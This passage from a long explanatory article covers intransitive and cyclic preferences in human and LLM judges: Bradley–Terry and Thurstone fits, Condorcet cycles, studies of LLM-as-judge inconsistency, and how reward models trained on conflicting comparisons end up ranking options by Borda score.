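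Comparisons can be transitive and still fail this test. Suppose a judge knows the correct order of X, Y and Z but presses the wrong button one time in five, however far apart the options are. X then beats Y, Y beats Z, and X beats Z, each 80% of the time. These results satisfy strong transitivity, but the log-odds around the loop sum to 1.39 + 1.39 − 1.39 = 1.39. To fit the Bradley–Terry model, X would have to beat Z 94% of the time. The sum can also be nonzero just because the curve is slightly wrong, as it would be if the coffees followed Thurstone's model exactly.

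An exact fit becomes less likely as the list grows. Ten options have 45 preference probabilities, but their scores contain only nine free numbers because the zero point is arbitrary. An exact fit therefore requires the other 36 probabilities to satisfy loop conditions, and real data will almost never satisfy them all. In practice, an adviser needs to know how large the misfit is and whether it affects the recommendation. For the Vienna students, the Bradley–Terry model would predict from the other two results that 65% prefer St. Gallen to Stockholm, but the actual figure is 59%. Cattelan's fitted Thurstone scores also put Barcelona slightly above St. Gallen (0.333 to 0.325), although St. Gallen won their direct comparison by 144 to 134. The six universities' majority results contain no cycle, so some set of scores would match every winner, but the best-fitting Thurstone scores do not.

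### Mixtures of consistent rankings

The ten laptop buyers violate even weak transitivity as a group, but each of them has a consistent ranking, and this limits what their combined results can look like. Anyone who ranks A above C must also rank A above B or B above C. Otherwise the person would have C above B and B above A, and so C above A. The share that prefers A to C can therefore be no larger than the other two shares combined:

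p(A,C) ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C)

This is the triangle inequality, which also holds for distances, since going directly from one town to another is never longer than going through a third. Applying it in both directions around the loop shows that p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) must lie between 1 and 2. Any shares that satisfy moderate transitivity meet this condition, but some cycles also meet it.

For the laptops, the sum is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2, the most that a mixture of consistent rankings allows. A consistent person can agree with at most two of the three majority results, so all ten people must agree with exactly two. We can therefore recover the original groups from the pairwise results. The three people who prefer B to A must agree with the other two results, so they rank the laptops B, C, A. Similarly, the three who prefer C to B rank them C, A, B, and the four who prefer A to C rank them A, B,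 C.

If C had beaten A by 7–3 instead of 6–4, the sum would have been 2.1, which is possible only if at least one of the ten has circular preferences. The triangle inequality therefore distinguishes cycles that disagreement alone could produce from cycles that it couldn't. Satisfying the inequality doesn't prove that disagreement caused the cycle, because a single judge with circular preferences and some noise could also give 7–3, 7–3 and 6–4. The same reasoning applies to an LLM that gives varying answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models such an LLM as switching between several coherent orderings and recovers those orderings from the pooled answers.

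For long lists, satisfying the triangle inequality is necessary but not sufficient. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) treats the possible results as weighted averages of single rankings, which must satisfy many other inequalities. It concludes that a full list of even the simplest of these, with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, is infeasible.

### How likely are cycles among many answers?

A reward model gives each answer one number, so it has the same limits. Liu and colleagues require only that, of two answers, the one most labelers prefer gets the higher reward. They prove that, when no pair is tied, such rewards exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle, which is a cycle of majority results like the one for the laptops. This result applies the representation theorem for finite lists to majority preferences.

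They then ask how likely a Condorcet cycle is. They assume that each labeler independently draws a strict ranking of all the answers at random. In the simplest version, called "impartial culture", all rankings are equally likely. With three labelers and three answers, the first labeler can have any ranking. For a cycle, the second must have one of the two rankings, out of six, that rotate the first labeler's, and the third must have the other one. The chance of a cycle is therefore 2/6 × 1/6 = 1/18, or 5.6%.

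For a longer list, Liu and colleagues split the answers into separate groups of three. The groups are independent, so with three labelers and *n* answers, the chance of no cycle is at most 17/18 raised to the power *n*/3 (rounded down). The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 44% with 30 answers, 85% with 100 and 99.7% with 300. The true chances are higher, because 30 answers contain 4,060 trios and the calculation uses only ten of them.

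The second version allows some answers to be better than others. Each answer has a weight, and each labeler builds a ranking by using Luce's rule to pick a first answer, then the next from those that remain, until all are ranked. With any fixed number of labelers, three or more, a cycle again becomes nearly certain as the number of answers grows, provided that the ratio between the highest and lowest weights stays below some limit. However, the guarantee is much weaker. If the best answer has twice the weight of the worst, the formula in the proof guarantees at least a 50% chance of a cycle only once there are about 29,000 answers with three labelers, or about 17 million with five. The formula gives a lower bound, so the true chance may be much higher.

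This second result also has limited bearing on human preferences, because its cycles arise from small samples of labelers, whose majority sometimes differs from the population's. When labelers rank by Luce's rule, the share of the whole population that prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the population's preferences contain no cycle and a reward model could represent them perfectly. For a given list of answers with different weights, adding enough labelers would make the cycles disappear. The laptop cycle, however, would remain even if a thousand more people joined in the same proportions.

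Real labelers fit these assumptions only partly. In RLHF they usually see two answers to a question, not hundreds, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labelers typically rank only a few. Real people also have ties, and in Vienna 67 of the 303 students had no preference between Milan and Barcelona. People also tend to agree far more than impartial culture implies, under which every pair would split close to 50–50. Only three of the 15 pairs of universities were closer than 55–45, and London beat all five others. But universities may differ more obviously than AI answers do. Sun and colleagues pointed out that one model's answers to the same question are often about equally good. Small panels would often produce cycles among such answers, but these cycles would do little harm because the answers are so close in quality.

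The assumptions may also make lasting cycles look too rare. Luce's rule doesn't allow for blocs with firmly different tastes, such as the laptop buyers, and these blocs produce cycles in a whole population. Combining several performance measures can also produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated trios of measures, such as accuracy and running time, as votes on which language models were better, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. An adviser that recommends whichever laptop wins on most criteria could have the same problem.

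Scores can sometimes identify the best option even when the comparisons contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which one answer beats each of three others, with 51% to 53% of the vote, while those three form a cycle. Scores can't reproduce all six results, but they can still put the winning answer first. An option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes is called a Condorcet winner. Under the same assumptions, a Condorcet winner also becomes rare as the list grows, but slowly. With three labelers, its probability is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves it.

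## How often do people and AI judges prefer in circles, and why?

Experiments have found that people and LLM judges prefer in circles in anywhere from 0% to more than 20% of the trios tested. Much of that spread depends on what researchers count as a preference when a judge gives different answers to the same question. Psychologists faced this problem with human subjects decades before anyone used an LLM as a judge.

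### Circular choices in people

In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| K | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| L | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

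Partner J is ahead of K on intelligence and wealth, K is ahead of L on intelligence and looks, and L is ahead of J on looks and wealth. A student who always picked the partner ahead on more criteria would therefore choose in a circle, preferring J to K, K to L, and L to J. Seventeen students chose this way, and none chose in the opposite circle. Another 21 ranked the partners by intelligence, 12 ranked them by looks, and nobody ranked them by wealth.

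Random error is a poor explanation for all 17 circles running in the same direction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both directions would be equally likely, and the chance of all 17 going this way would be about 1 in 131,000. But May asked each student about each pair only once, so a student who thought mostly of looks during one question and mostly of wealth during another could answer in a circle without having circular preferences at any one moment.

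The psychologist Amos Tversky asked each question many times. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he used five gambles.

| Prize | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a wheel. The chances for neighbouring gambles differ by about four percentage points, which is hard to see on a wheel, so Tversky expected people to ignore the chances and take the larger prize. The chances for the $5.00 and $4.00 gambles differ by 17 points, and he expected people to notice this and take the better chance. Someone who does both prefers $5.00 to $4.75, $4.75 to $4.50, and so on down to $4.00, but also prefers $4.00 to $5.00.

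Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed most likely to show this pattern. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity in the direction he expected, and the violation was statistically significant by his test for five of them. Because of the screening, these numbers don't show how common the pattern is. His test was also too lenient. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected it in 1985 and found a significant violation for only one of the eight.

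Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a more basic objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), that a person who switches between several consistent rankings can violate weak stochastic transitivity, just as the ten laptop buyers do as a group. They tested instead whether any mixture of consistent rankings could produce a person's answers. For five options, such a mixture exists exactly when every trio satisfies the triangle inequality. In their own experiment, 18 people chose from three sets of five gambles, including Tversky's with the prizes raised to between $22.40 and $28.00 for inflation. Each person again saw every pair 20 times. A mixture of consistent rankings was compatible with nearly all the results, and with the data from many earlier studies that had reported circular preferences.

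This test would have caught anyone who consistently followed Tversky's pattern. Such a person might always take $5.00 over $4.50, $4.50 over $4.00, and $4.00 over $5.00, so the three shares would sum to 3, above the limit of 2. But the test can miss less regular cycles, as the psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected in the same year. Someone who follows a cycle half the time and its reverse the other half picks each option in a pair 50% of the time and passes. The experiments are therefore good evidence that few people have preferences that always cycle in one direction, at least for gambles, but they don't rule out occasional cycles.

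### Circular choices in LLM judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. They picked trios of models with large or small gaps in performance and had two judges compare the three models' answers to each instruction in pairs. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the preference probabilities. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which each judge's preferences were not transitive.

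| Gap between first and second model | Gap between second and third | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| large | small | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| small | large | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| small | small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of three results are circular. GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to that rate. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, and was least consistent when all three models it compared were closely matched.

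Averaging removes most of these cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle. A few cycles appeared when they asked GPT-4-Turbo about each pair only once, in a random order.

Some models still changed places in the rankings when Claude 3 Opus replaced Llama 3 70B as the baseline. This can happen without any cycle. Suppose model A beats the baseline 70% of the time and model B beats it 75% of the time, but A wins 55% of their direct comparisons. Ranking by win rate against the baseline puts B above A, although A beats B more often than not. These results violate strong stochastic transitivity.

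To remove this dependence, Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other in a round-robin tournament and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. The new ranking was closer to the one that human voters produce on Chatbot Arena. Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. For 20 models, that means about 13 of the 190 pairs are in the wrong order instead of 17. In the full tournament, a new model has to meet every other model on the list. A shorter version matches it only with models whose scores are close to its current estimated score. On a list of 20, this takes five opponents instead of 19 and gives nearly the same ranking.

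Both judges date from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about newer ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 LLMs on SAGE, a set of 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, one model wrote all six. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard version, where even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases.

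That figure doesn't mean that a quarter of trios were circular. SAGE measures how often verdicts change when the two answers swap places. It also measures the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed, and this second measure includes reversals within a single pair. Feng and colleagues applied both measures to people, who contradicted themselves on as many as 33% of pairs in the complex tasks and whose verdicts needed about 6.5 changes per question. Each question had six answers, which make 15 pairs, so about five pairs per question had contradictory verdicts, and each of those needs at least one change. At most 1.5 of the 6.5 changes could therefore come from cycles and other conflicts between pairs.

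### Near-ties

The simplest explanation for circles is that the options are almost equally good. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that most inconsistency comes from closely matched pairs and does little damage to the final ranking. Gaps between Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds, so they measure how strongly an unexpected result counts against the ranking. In the coffee example, X leads Y by 0.69 and Z by 2.08, so a taster's preference for Z over X counts three times as much against the ranking as a preference for Y over X.

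They tested the argument by simulating several judges that each agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges that erred mostly on pairs far apart in quality produced much worse rankings than those that erred on close pairs, although a simple count of errors would rate them equally.

They then had six LLM judges compare 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand, and also compare 200 student essays. The reference ranking came from human ratings. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The judges were indeed more consistent when the texts were further apart. For example, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the school-text pairs in the closest quarter and 96% of those in the furthest quarter.

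Strict cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, rounded to 0.0% of trios for every judge. In at most 4.9% of trios, a judge preferred A to B and B to C but tied A with C. Judges far more often tied A with B and B with C but preferred one of A and C to the other, which happened in 3.6% to 29.3% of trios. This last pattern can be sensible. If a judge notices only differences of more than half a point, essays worth 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 will produce two ties and one clear preference.

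The damage to the rankings was also small. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs when the order of the texts was swapped, and chose whichever text came first on the rest. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, almost the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78% of pairs. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. The overall rate of non-transitive trios had a correlation of −0.61, which was not statistically significant with so few data points.

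The figure of 0.0% depends heavily on treating changed verdicts as ties. Suppose an LLM judge prefers each laptop as often as the ten buyers do, regardless of order. Single answers would form a circle, in one direction or the other, 33% of the time. If a preference counted only when the judge gave the same answer twice, a circle would appear less than 9% of the time. Brocai and Becker's method therefore removes accidental circles, but also most circles made of real but weak preferences. Their texts may also make circles unlikely, because each set varies mainly in one quality, such as ease of reading. Options that differ on several criteria, like May's marriage partners, can produce circles even when they aren't close on any of them.

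Strict cycles do appear when judges answer only once. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) asked three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, to decide who should get help first. The models compared the questionnaires of homeless single adults, families and young people in St. Louis, and the records of 500 emergency patients, for a random 40% of all pairs. The coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when no trio is circular and 0 when as many as possible are, ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. At most a quarter of the trios in a long list can be circular, so roughly 2% to 5% of trios were.

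A ranking can hide such circles. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest consistency on the family data, at 0.79, but its rankings agreed more closely across two separate runs than the other two models' did. So a household's place on the list may be stable and still depend on how the ranking method happens to resolve contradictory comparisons.

Pokharel and colleagues also argue that these circles are not Bradley–Terry noise among similar cases. In their simulation, adding items made circles rarer, whereas in the real data the share of circular trios stayed the same as the list grew. However, their simulation places the items at equal steps, so a longer list covers a wider range of scores and contains mostly pairs that are far apart. The real lists were random samples of different sizes from the same cases. A trio is as likely to be circular in a small random sample as in a large one, so the share would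 stay constant whatever caused the circles. Near-ties could therefore still explain the triage results.

### Several consistent orderings

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* offers a different explanation by likening repeated answers from one LLM to votes from people with different tastes. The study gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model answered every question repeatedly, in four wordings and with the options in both orders.

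The researchers first checked whether a single list of scores plus noise could explain the answers. They measured how far, on average, the preference probabilities fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this with simulated answers from a model in which only the gap between two items' scores matters. The real shortfall was larger in nearly all cases. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete more often than a male executive, and the executive more often than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. These three preferences form a cycle, although most of the violations the researchers counted need not involve one.

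The excess remained within each combination of wording and order, but its size varied greatly. It was typically about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With many thousands of answers, a test can detect departures far too small to affect a recommendation.

Failing this test rules out a single ordering with equally noisy judgments, but not one in which some judgments are noisier than others. Suppose a model has precise population estimates for two cities and only a vague estimate for a third, larger city. It might order the first two correctly 99% of the time but put the third above the smallest only 75% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then fails, even though one ranking fits every majority result. Thurstone's Case V assumes equal noise, but more general versions of his model allow for these differences.

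The researchers next fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each component *k* of the mixture has its own list of scores *s*, a weight π giving how often the LLM uses that list, and a probability α of tossing a coin instead. The probability that item *i* beats item *j* is then

P(*i* beats *j*) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(*s*ᵢₖ − *s*ⱼₖ)]

With one component and no coin tosses, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With more components, the weighted average can produce cycles even though each component has a consistent ranking. In the laptop example, three components weighted by group size, each almost always following one group's ranking, would reproduce the results almost exactly.

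The effective number of components ranged from one to almost five, the maximum allowed, and varied by task as well as by model. Gemma 4 31B needed only one list of scores for moral dilemmas, populations and half-lives, but about three for jokes. In the human answers to the moral dilemmas, one component with 59% of the weight gave high scores to protecting children and pregnant women, and another with 26% gave high scores to protecting doctors, executives and other high-status people.

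Different orderings don't always reflect different values. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third among the 50 cities in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the main component. Only one order of the cities is correct, so the components describe different mistakes, and averaging them is not a way to respect different tastes.

A more flexible model always fits its training data at least as well as a simpler one, so the researchers hid one fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat the single-list model in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is good evidence that a single Bradley–Terry list misses regular patterns, but weaker evidence that the LLM really switches between separate rankings, because errors related across pairs could produce similar data. The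 researchers acknowledge this limitation.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the mixture explanation more directly. They showed five LLMs pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, taken from an earlier study, and asked which act was worse. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness. Five LLMs, six levels of severity and two presentation orders gave 60 complete sets of choices, each covering all 21 pairs of principles. The researchers used the probabilities that the LLM assigned to the answers "1" and "2" instead of asking repeatedly, so chance variation between repeated answers could not create a cycle.

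In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking agreed with every majority preference. The other 24 each contained at least one cycle. With seven options, coin tosses would fit a single ranking only about 0.2% of the time, so the LLMs' choices were much more consistent than chance. A ranking held with at least 90% probability for every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

A mixture of consistent rankings fitted only 13 sets. In the 47 sets that failed this test, a Bradley–Terry mixture could not match the probabilities exactly either, however many components it had, because each component is equivalent to a mixture of consistent rankings. People who rank by Luce's rule produce Bradley–Terry shares, and people who pick any ranking at random split evenly on each pair.

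The two studies used different models and materials, and Wasson and colleagues had to switch off reasoning to read the probabilities. Each of their sets also showed each pair in only one order, so a preference for the first or second position could have distorted the probabilities. When they averaged each LLM's answers over all severities and both orders, four of the five LLMs fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. They regard this as an artefact of averaging, because for three of these four LLMs the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. But averaging over both orders also cancels position effects, and because they averaged over severities at the same time, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from cancelling those effects.

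### Position, wording and weak judges

A judge that can't tell two options apart may choose by position, which alone can produce a circle. Suppose it always chooses the first option, and an adviser shows it A then B, B then C, and C then A. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, whatever the options are. In a test of 1,120 answer pairs, Feng and colleagues found that swapping the order made Llama 3 8B inconsistent 76% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 25% of the time.

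In the moral-values experiment, swapping the order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok 4.1 Fast rated physical harm the worst violation in one order and the second-least serious in the other. An adviser can therefore learn little about such a judge's preferences from a single order.

Showing each pair in both orders removes a constant position effect but not every violation. Xu and colleagues averaged both orders and still found non-transitive preferences on individual instructions. In the data from *Multiple latent orderings*, each item also appeared in both positions equally often. If a position always added the same amount to an item's score, pairs with larger score gaps would still have larger preference probabilities after averaging, so strong stochastic transitivity would hold. The excess violations therefore need another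 cause, such as a position effect that varies from pair to pair.

The wording of a question could be another cause. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) took 80 questions in eight categories and had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each. Twenty language models answered all five versions, and two judges, GPT-5 and the smaller M-Prometheus-14B, compared every pair of answers. For each version, the researchers counted cycles of three and four models, including cycles that involved some ties. Versions with more cycles produced rankings further from Chatbot Arena's.

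They then kept only the half of the versions in each category that had the fewest cycles. The average distance from Chatbot Arena's ranking, where 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the reverse, fell from 0.068 to 0.056 for GPT-5 and from 0.083 to 0.070 for M-Prometheus. Filtering helped each judge in only five of the eight categories. It made GPT-5's ranking worse in the humanities, for example.

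These results show that a high number of cycles can be a sign of an unreliable comparison, but they don't show that the wording confused the judge. The models that wrote the answers also received the paraphrases, so the answers changed too. A question that all the models answer about equally well would also produce many cycles and a poor ranking. Filtering out that question would be justified even if near-ties were the only cause of its cycles. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues also varied the judge's instructions, which is a cleaner test of wording effects.

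A judge can also change its criteria from pair to pair, as May's students may have done. Feng and colleagues call this "situational preference". They had the judges write down their own criteria before comparing answers, which reduced changes of verdict within pairs by 16.1% and violations of a consistent ranking by 11.0%. Panels of LLMs improved results by up to 15%, and more reasoning helped only slightly. The improvement from written criteria suggests that shifting criteria cause some of the inconsistency, but most of the inconsistency remained.

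A weaker judge makes all these problems worse, as the large gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo suggests. Brocai and Becker also found that the larger model in a family generally produced fewer non-transitive trios. But a stronger judge still has to compare some options that are equally good, and its criteria can still conflict.

### Tracing the cause of one cycle

An adviser can check which of these causes produced a particular cycle. Suppose an LLM judge, asked ten times about each pair of laptops, gives the same results as the ten buyers. The adviser should first ask about each pair equally often in both orders. If the judge prefers C to A only when C comes first, it has no settled preference between them.

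If order makes no difference, the weakest result, C over A by six to four, needs more answers because it could easily be chance. If the judge had no preference between A and C, it would favour C at least 60 times in 100 only about 3% of the time, so 60 out of 100 would make a tie unlikely. The adviser could then ask the judge to write down its criteria, such as weight, battery life and price, and compare the laptops again. If the cycle disappears, the judge was probably using different criteria for different pairs.

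If the cycle survives, the triangle inequality tests whether a mixture of consistent rankings could explain it. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three results, so under any such mixture the three shares sum to at most 2. The laptop shares just satisfy this limit. Shares of 80% for all three pairs would sum to 2.4, which would rule out any mixture of consistent rankings if there were enough answers to exclude chance. The judge would then have to prefer in a circle at least 40% of the time.

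## What does a reward model learn from inconsistent comparisons?

A reward model gives every option one number, so it can't reproduce a cycle. Training still produces scores, because it only finds the numbers that make the observed answers most probable. For the three laptops, those numbers depend on how often people answer each question.

### Fitting the three laptops

Suppose each of the ten people answers all three questions once. A wins 7 comparisons against B and 4 against C, for 11 wins out of 20. B wins 10 and C wins 9. The Bradley–Terry fit must match each laptop's expected wins to its actual wins. Scores of 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C do this, so A comes first.

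These scores imply that A beats C 57% of the time, but A actually won only 40% of those comparisons. They predict 5.7 wins for A over C, where A had 4, and 5.3 wins over B, where A had 7. The two errors cancel, so A's predicted total of 11 wins matches its actual total.

The scores also hide the conflict. They would be the same for nearly indifferent buyers, of whom 53% preferred A to B, 53% preferred B to C and 57% preferred A to C. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell those buyers from the ten real ones, of whom 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C.

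### Asking about one pair more often

Now suppose people compare A and C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, and answer in the same proportions as before. A wins 40 of its 100 comparisons with C, so it has 47 wins out of 110 overall. C has 63 out of 110, and B still has 10 out of 20. The best-fitting scores are now −0.15 for A, 0 for B and 0.15 for C, so the order has reversed even though nobody's preferences have changed.

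| Pair | Observed share | Fit with equal numbers of questions | Fit with ten times as many A–C questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% | 46% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% | 46% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% | 58% |

The likelihood condition explains the reversal. If all three scores were equal, the model would predict that each laptop wins half its comparisons. With ten questions per pair, A wins one more than half and C wins one fewer than half, so A's score must rise and C's must fall. In each extra batch of ten A–C questions, A wins four, one fewer than equal scores predict. The first extra batch therefore cancels A's surplus and C's shortfall, and all three laptops tie. After the second, C leads.

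Asking about some pairs more often than others did no harm in the coffee example, because one list of scores matched every pair exactly. Extra questions about a pair then raise the expected and observed wins by the same amount. In a cycle, no list of scores can match every pair, so the fit has to balance errors on one pair against errors on another, and it gives more weight to pairs with more questions. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help, because the fit converges on the same scores.

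An adviser can easily cause this reversal by accident if it asks more questions about A and C to check that their close result isn't chance, then fits one set of scores to all the answers together. Fitting the scores to each pair's share of wins avoids the problem because every pair then counts equally. But this gives a pair with only a few answers as much weight as one with hundreds, even though its share may be mostly noise.

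### Why the even fit follows the Borda score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when every pair gets the same number of questions, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda scores, which are their average shares of wins. For the laptops, these are 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C. The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each option any score.

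The proof starts from the likelihood condition. Write p(*i*,*j*) for the share that prefers *i* to *j*, and *s*ᵢ for the score of option *i*. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, of strength λ, to keep the scores finite. At the best fit, every option satisfies

λ*s*ᵢ + sum over the other options *j* of σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) = sum over the other options *j* of p(*i*,*j*)

The right-hand side is the option's Borda score times its number of opponents. Now add one half to both sides. On the left, this one half is σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ), the chance that the option would beat itself, so the sum now runs over all the options, including *i*. The left-hand side has become F(*s*ᵢ), where

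F(*t*) = λ*t* + sum over all options *j* of σ(*t* − *s*ⱼ)

F is the same function for every option and always rises with *t*, so one option has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof fails when some pairs get more questions than others. Each term is then multiplied by the number of questions about that pair, so different options have different functions, and the scores may not rank the options in the same order as the win shares.

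Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. A labeller usually compares each answer with just one other, and a neural network can't score every text independently. The theorem describes what the training method would produce under ideal conditions, so if the Borda ranking has faults, better data and larger networks won't remove them.

### A majority favourite that loses

The Borda ranking can differ from the majority's even when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

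| Colour | Against red | Against green | Against blue | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five people rank blue first, and blue beats both red and green by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. Red still has the higher Borda score, because all five people prefer it to green. The Bradley–Terry fit scores red at 1.55, blue at 1.24 and green at 0, which implies that red beats blue 58% of the time, although blue actually beats red 60% of the time.

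This kind of conflict can occur only when strong stochastic transitivity fails. When that condition holds, the winner of a pair also does at least as well as the loser against every third option, so it must have the higher Borda score. Here, 60% prefer blue to red and 100% prefer red to green, so strong transitivity would require everyone to prefer blue to green, but only 60% do.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether real training behaves this way. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from the five people, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name its favourite colour. The model learned to answer red almost every time. When the comparisons included only red and blue, it learned to answer blue, so adding a colour that nobody ranks first changed the answer from blue to red. The researchers also simulated three equal groups whose preferences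 form a balanced cycle. All three colours then have the same Borda score, but small accidents of training broke the tie, and the trained model always answered green.

### The case for Borda

Red's victory is defensible because everyone ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last. An office choosing one colour for a shared meeting room might reasonably prefer the colour that nobody ranks last.

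Borda also respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks X above Y if everyone prefers X to Y. Anyone with a consistent ranking who puts Y above a third option then also puts X above it, so X does at least as well as Y against every other option and beats Y directly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), which criticises current reward models, counts this among Borda's strong guarantees.

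The Bradley–Terry fit also never ranks an option first if it loses to every other option, even when some pairs get more questions than others. The top-scoring option has an expected share of at least half in each of its comparisons, so it must have won at least half of them in total. An option that loses every head-to-head vote has won less than half.

However, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda is easy to manipulate. In the laptop example, the three people who rank the laptops B, C, A get their last choice when A wins. If all three claim to prefer C to B, C has 12 wins, A has 11 and B has 7. C now comes first, and all three prefer it to A. The risk is greatest when the raters know how a developer will use their answers and care about the outcome.

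Choosing between Borda and a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner means deciding what a group decision should achieve. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that developers who train reward models adopt Borda even when they mean to stay neutral.

### Near-duplicate options

An option's Borda score depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose a shop lists laptop C in two finishes, and the ten buyers don't care which one they get. B now has two opponents that it beats 70% of the time, and A has two that it loses to 60% of the time. B's average share of wins rises from 50% to 57%, A's falls from 55% to 50%, and each version of C has 47%, so B replaces A in first place.

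*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives two conditions for handling such copies well. An option and its near-copy should receive nearly the same score, and adding the copy should barely change the scores of the other options. The laptop fit meets only the first condition.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit fails in this way and proposed a weighted version that gives less weight to options that resemble others on the list. For example, giving each version of laptop C half the usual weight restores the original scores exactly. The researchers also had LLMs compare answers to a single question, with and without extra near-copies. The copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one.

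The weighting needs a measure of similarity, such as the distance between numerical summaries of two texts. If two flats have almost identical descriptions but one is on a quiet street and the other on a noisy one, an adviser that treats them as copies would give too little weight to that difference. Still, duplicates are common in training data written by language models, and a seller could add them on purpose.

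### When a few people care a lot

A comparison counts the same whether the person cares a great deal or hardly at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. An assistant trained with a reward model based on their comparisons would mention the grant less, which would greatly harm the few students who need it.

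No method can always identify the option with the higher average value from comparisons alone. Suppose half of a group values X three points above Y, and the other half values Y one point above X. X is better on average. If the first half valued X only one point above Y, and the other half valued Y three points above X, Y would be better on average. The comparisons would split 50–50 in both cases. Numerical ratings could distinguish the two cases if people used the same scale.

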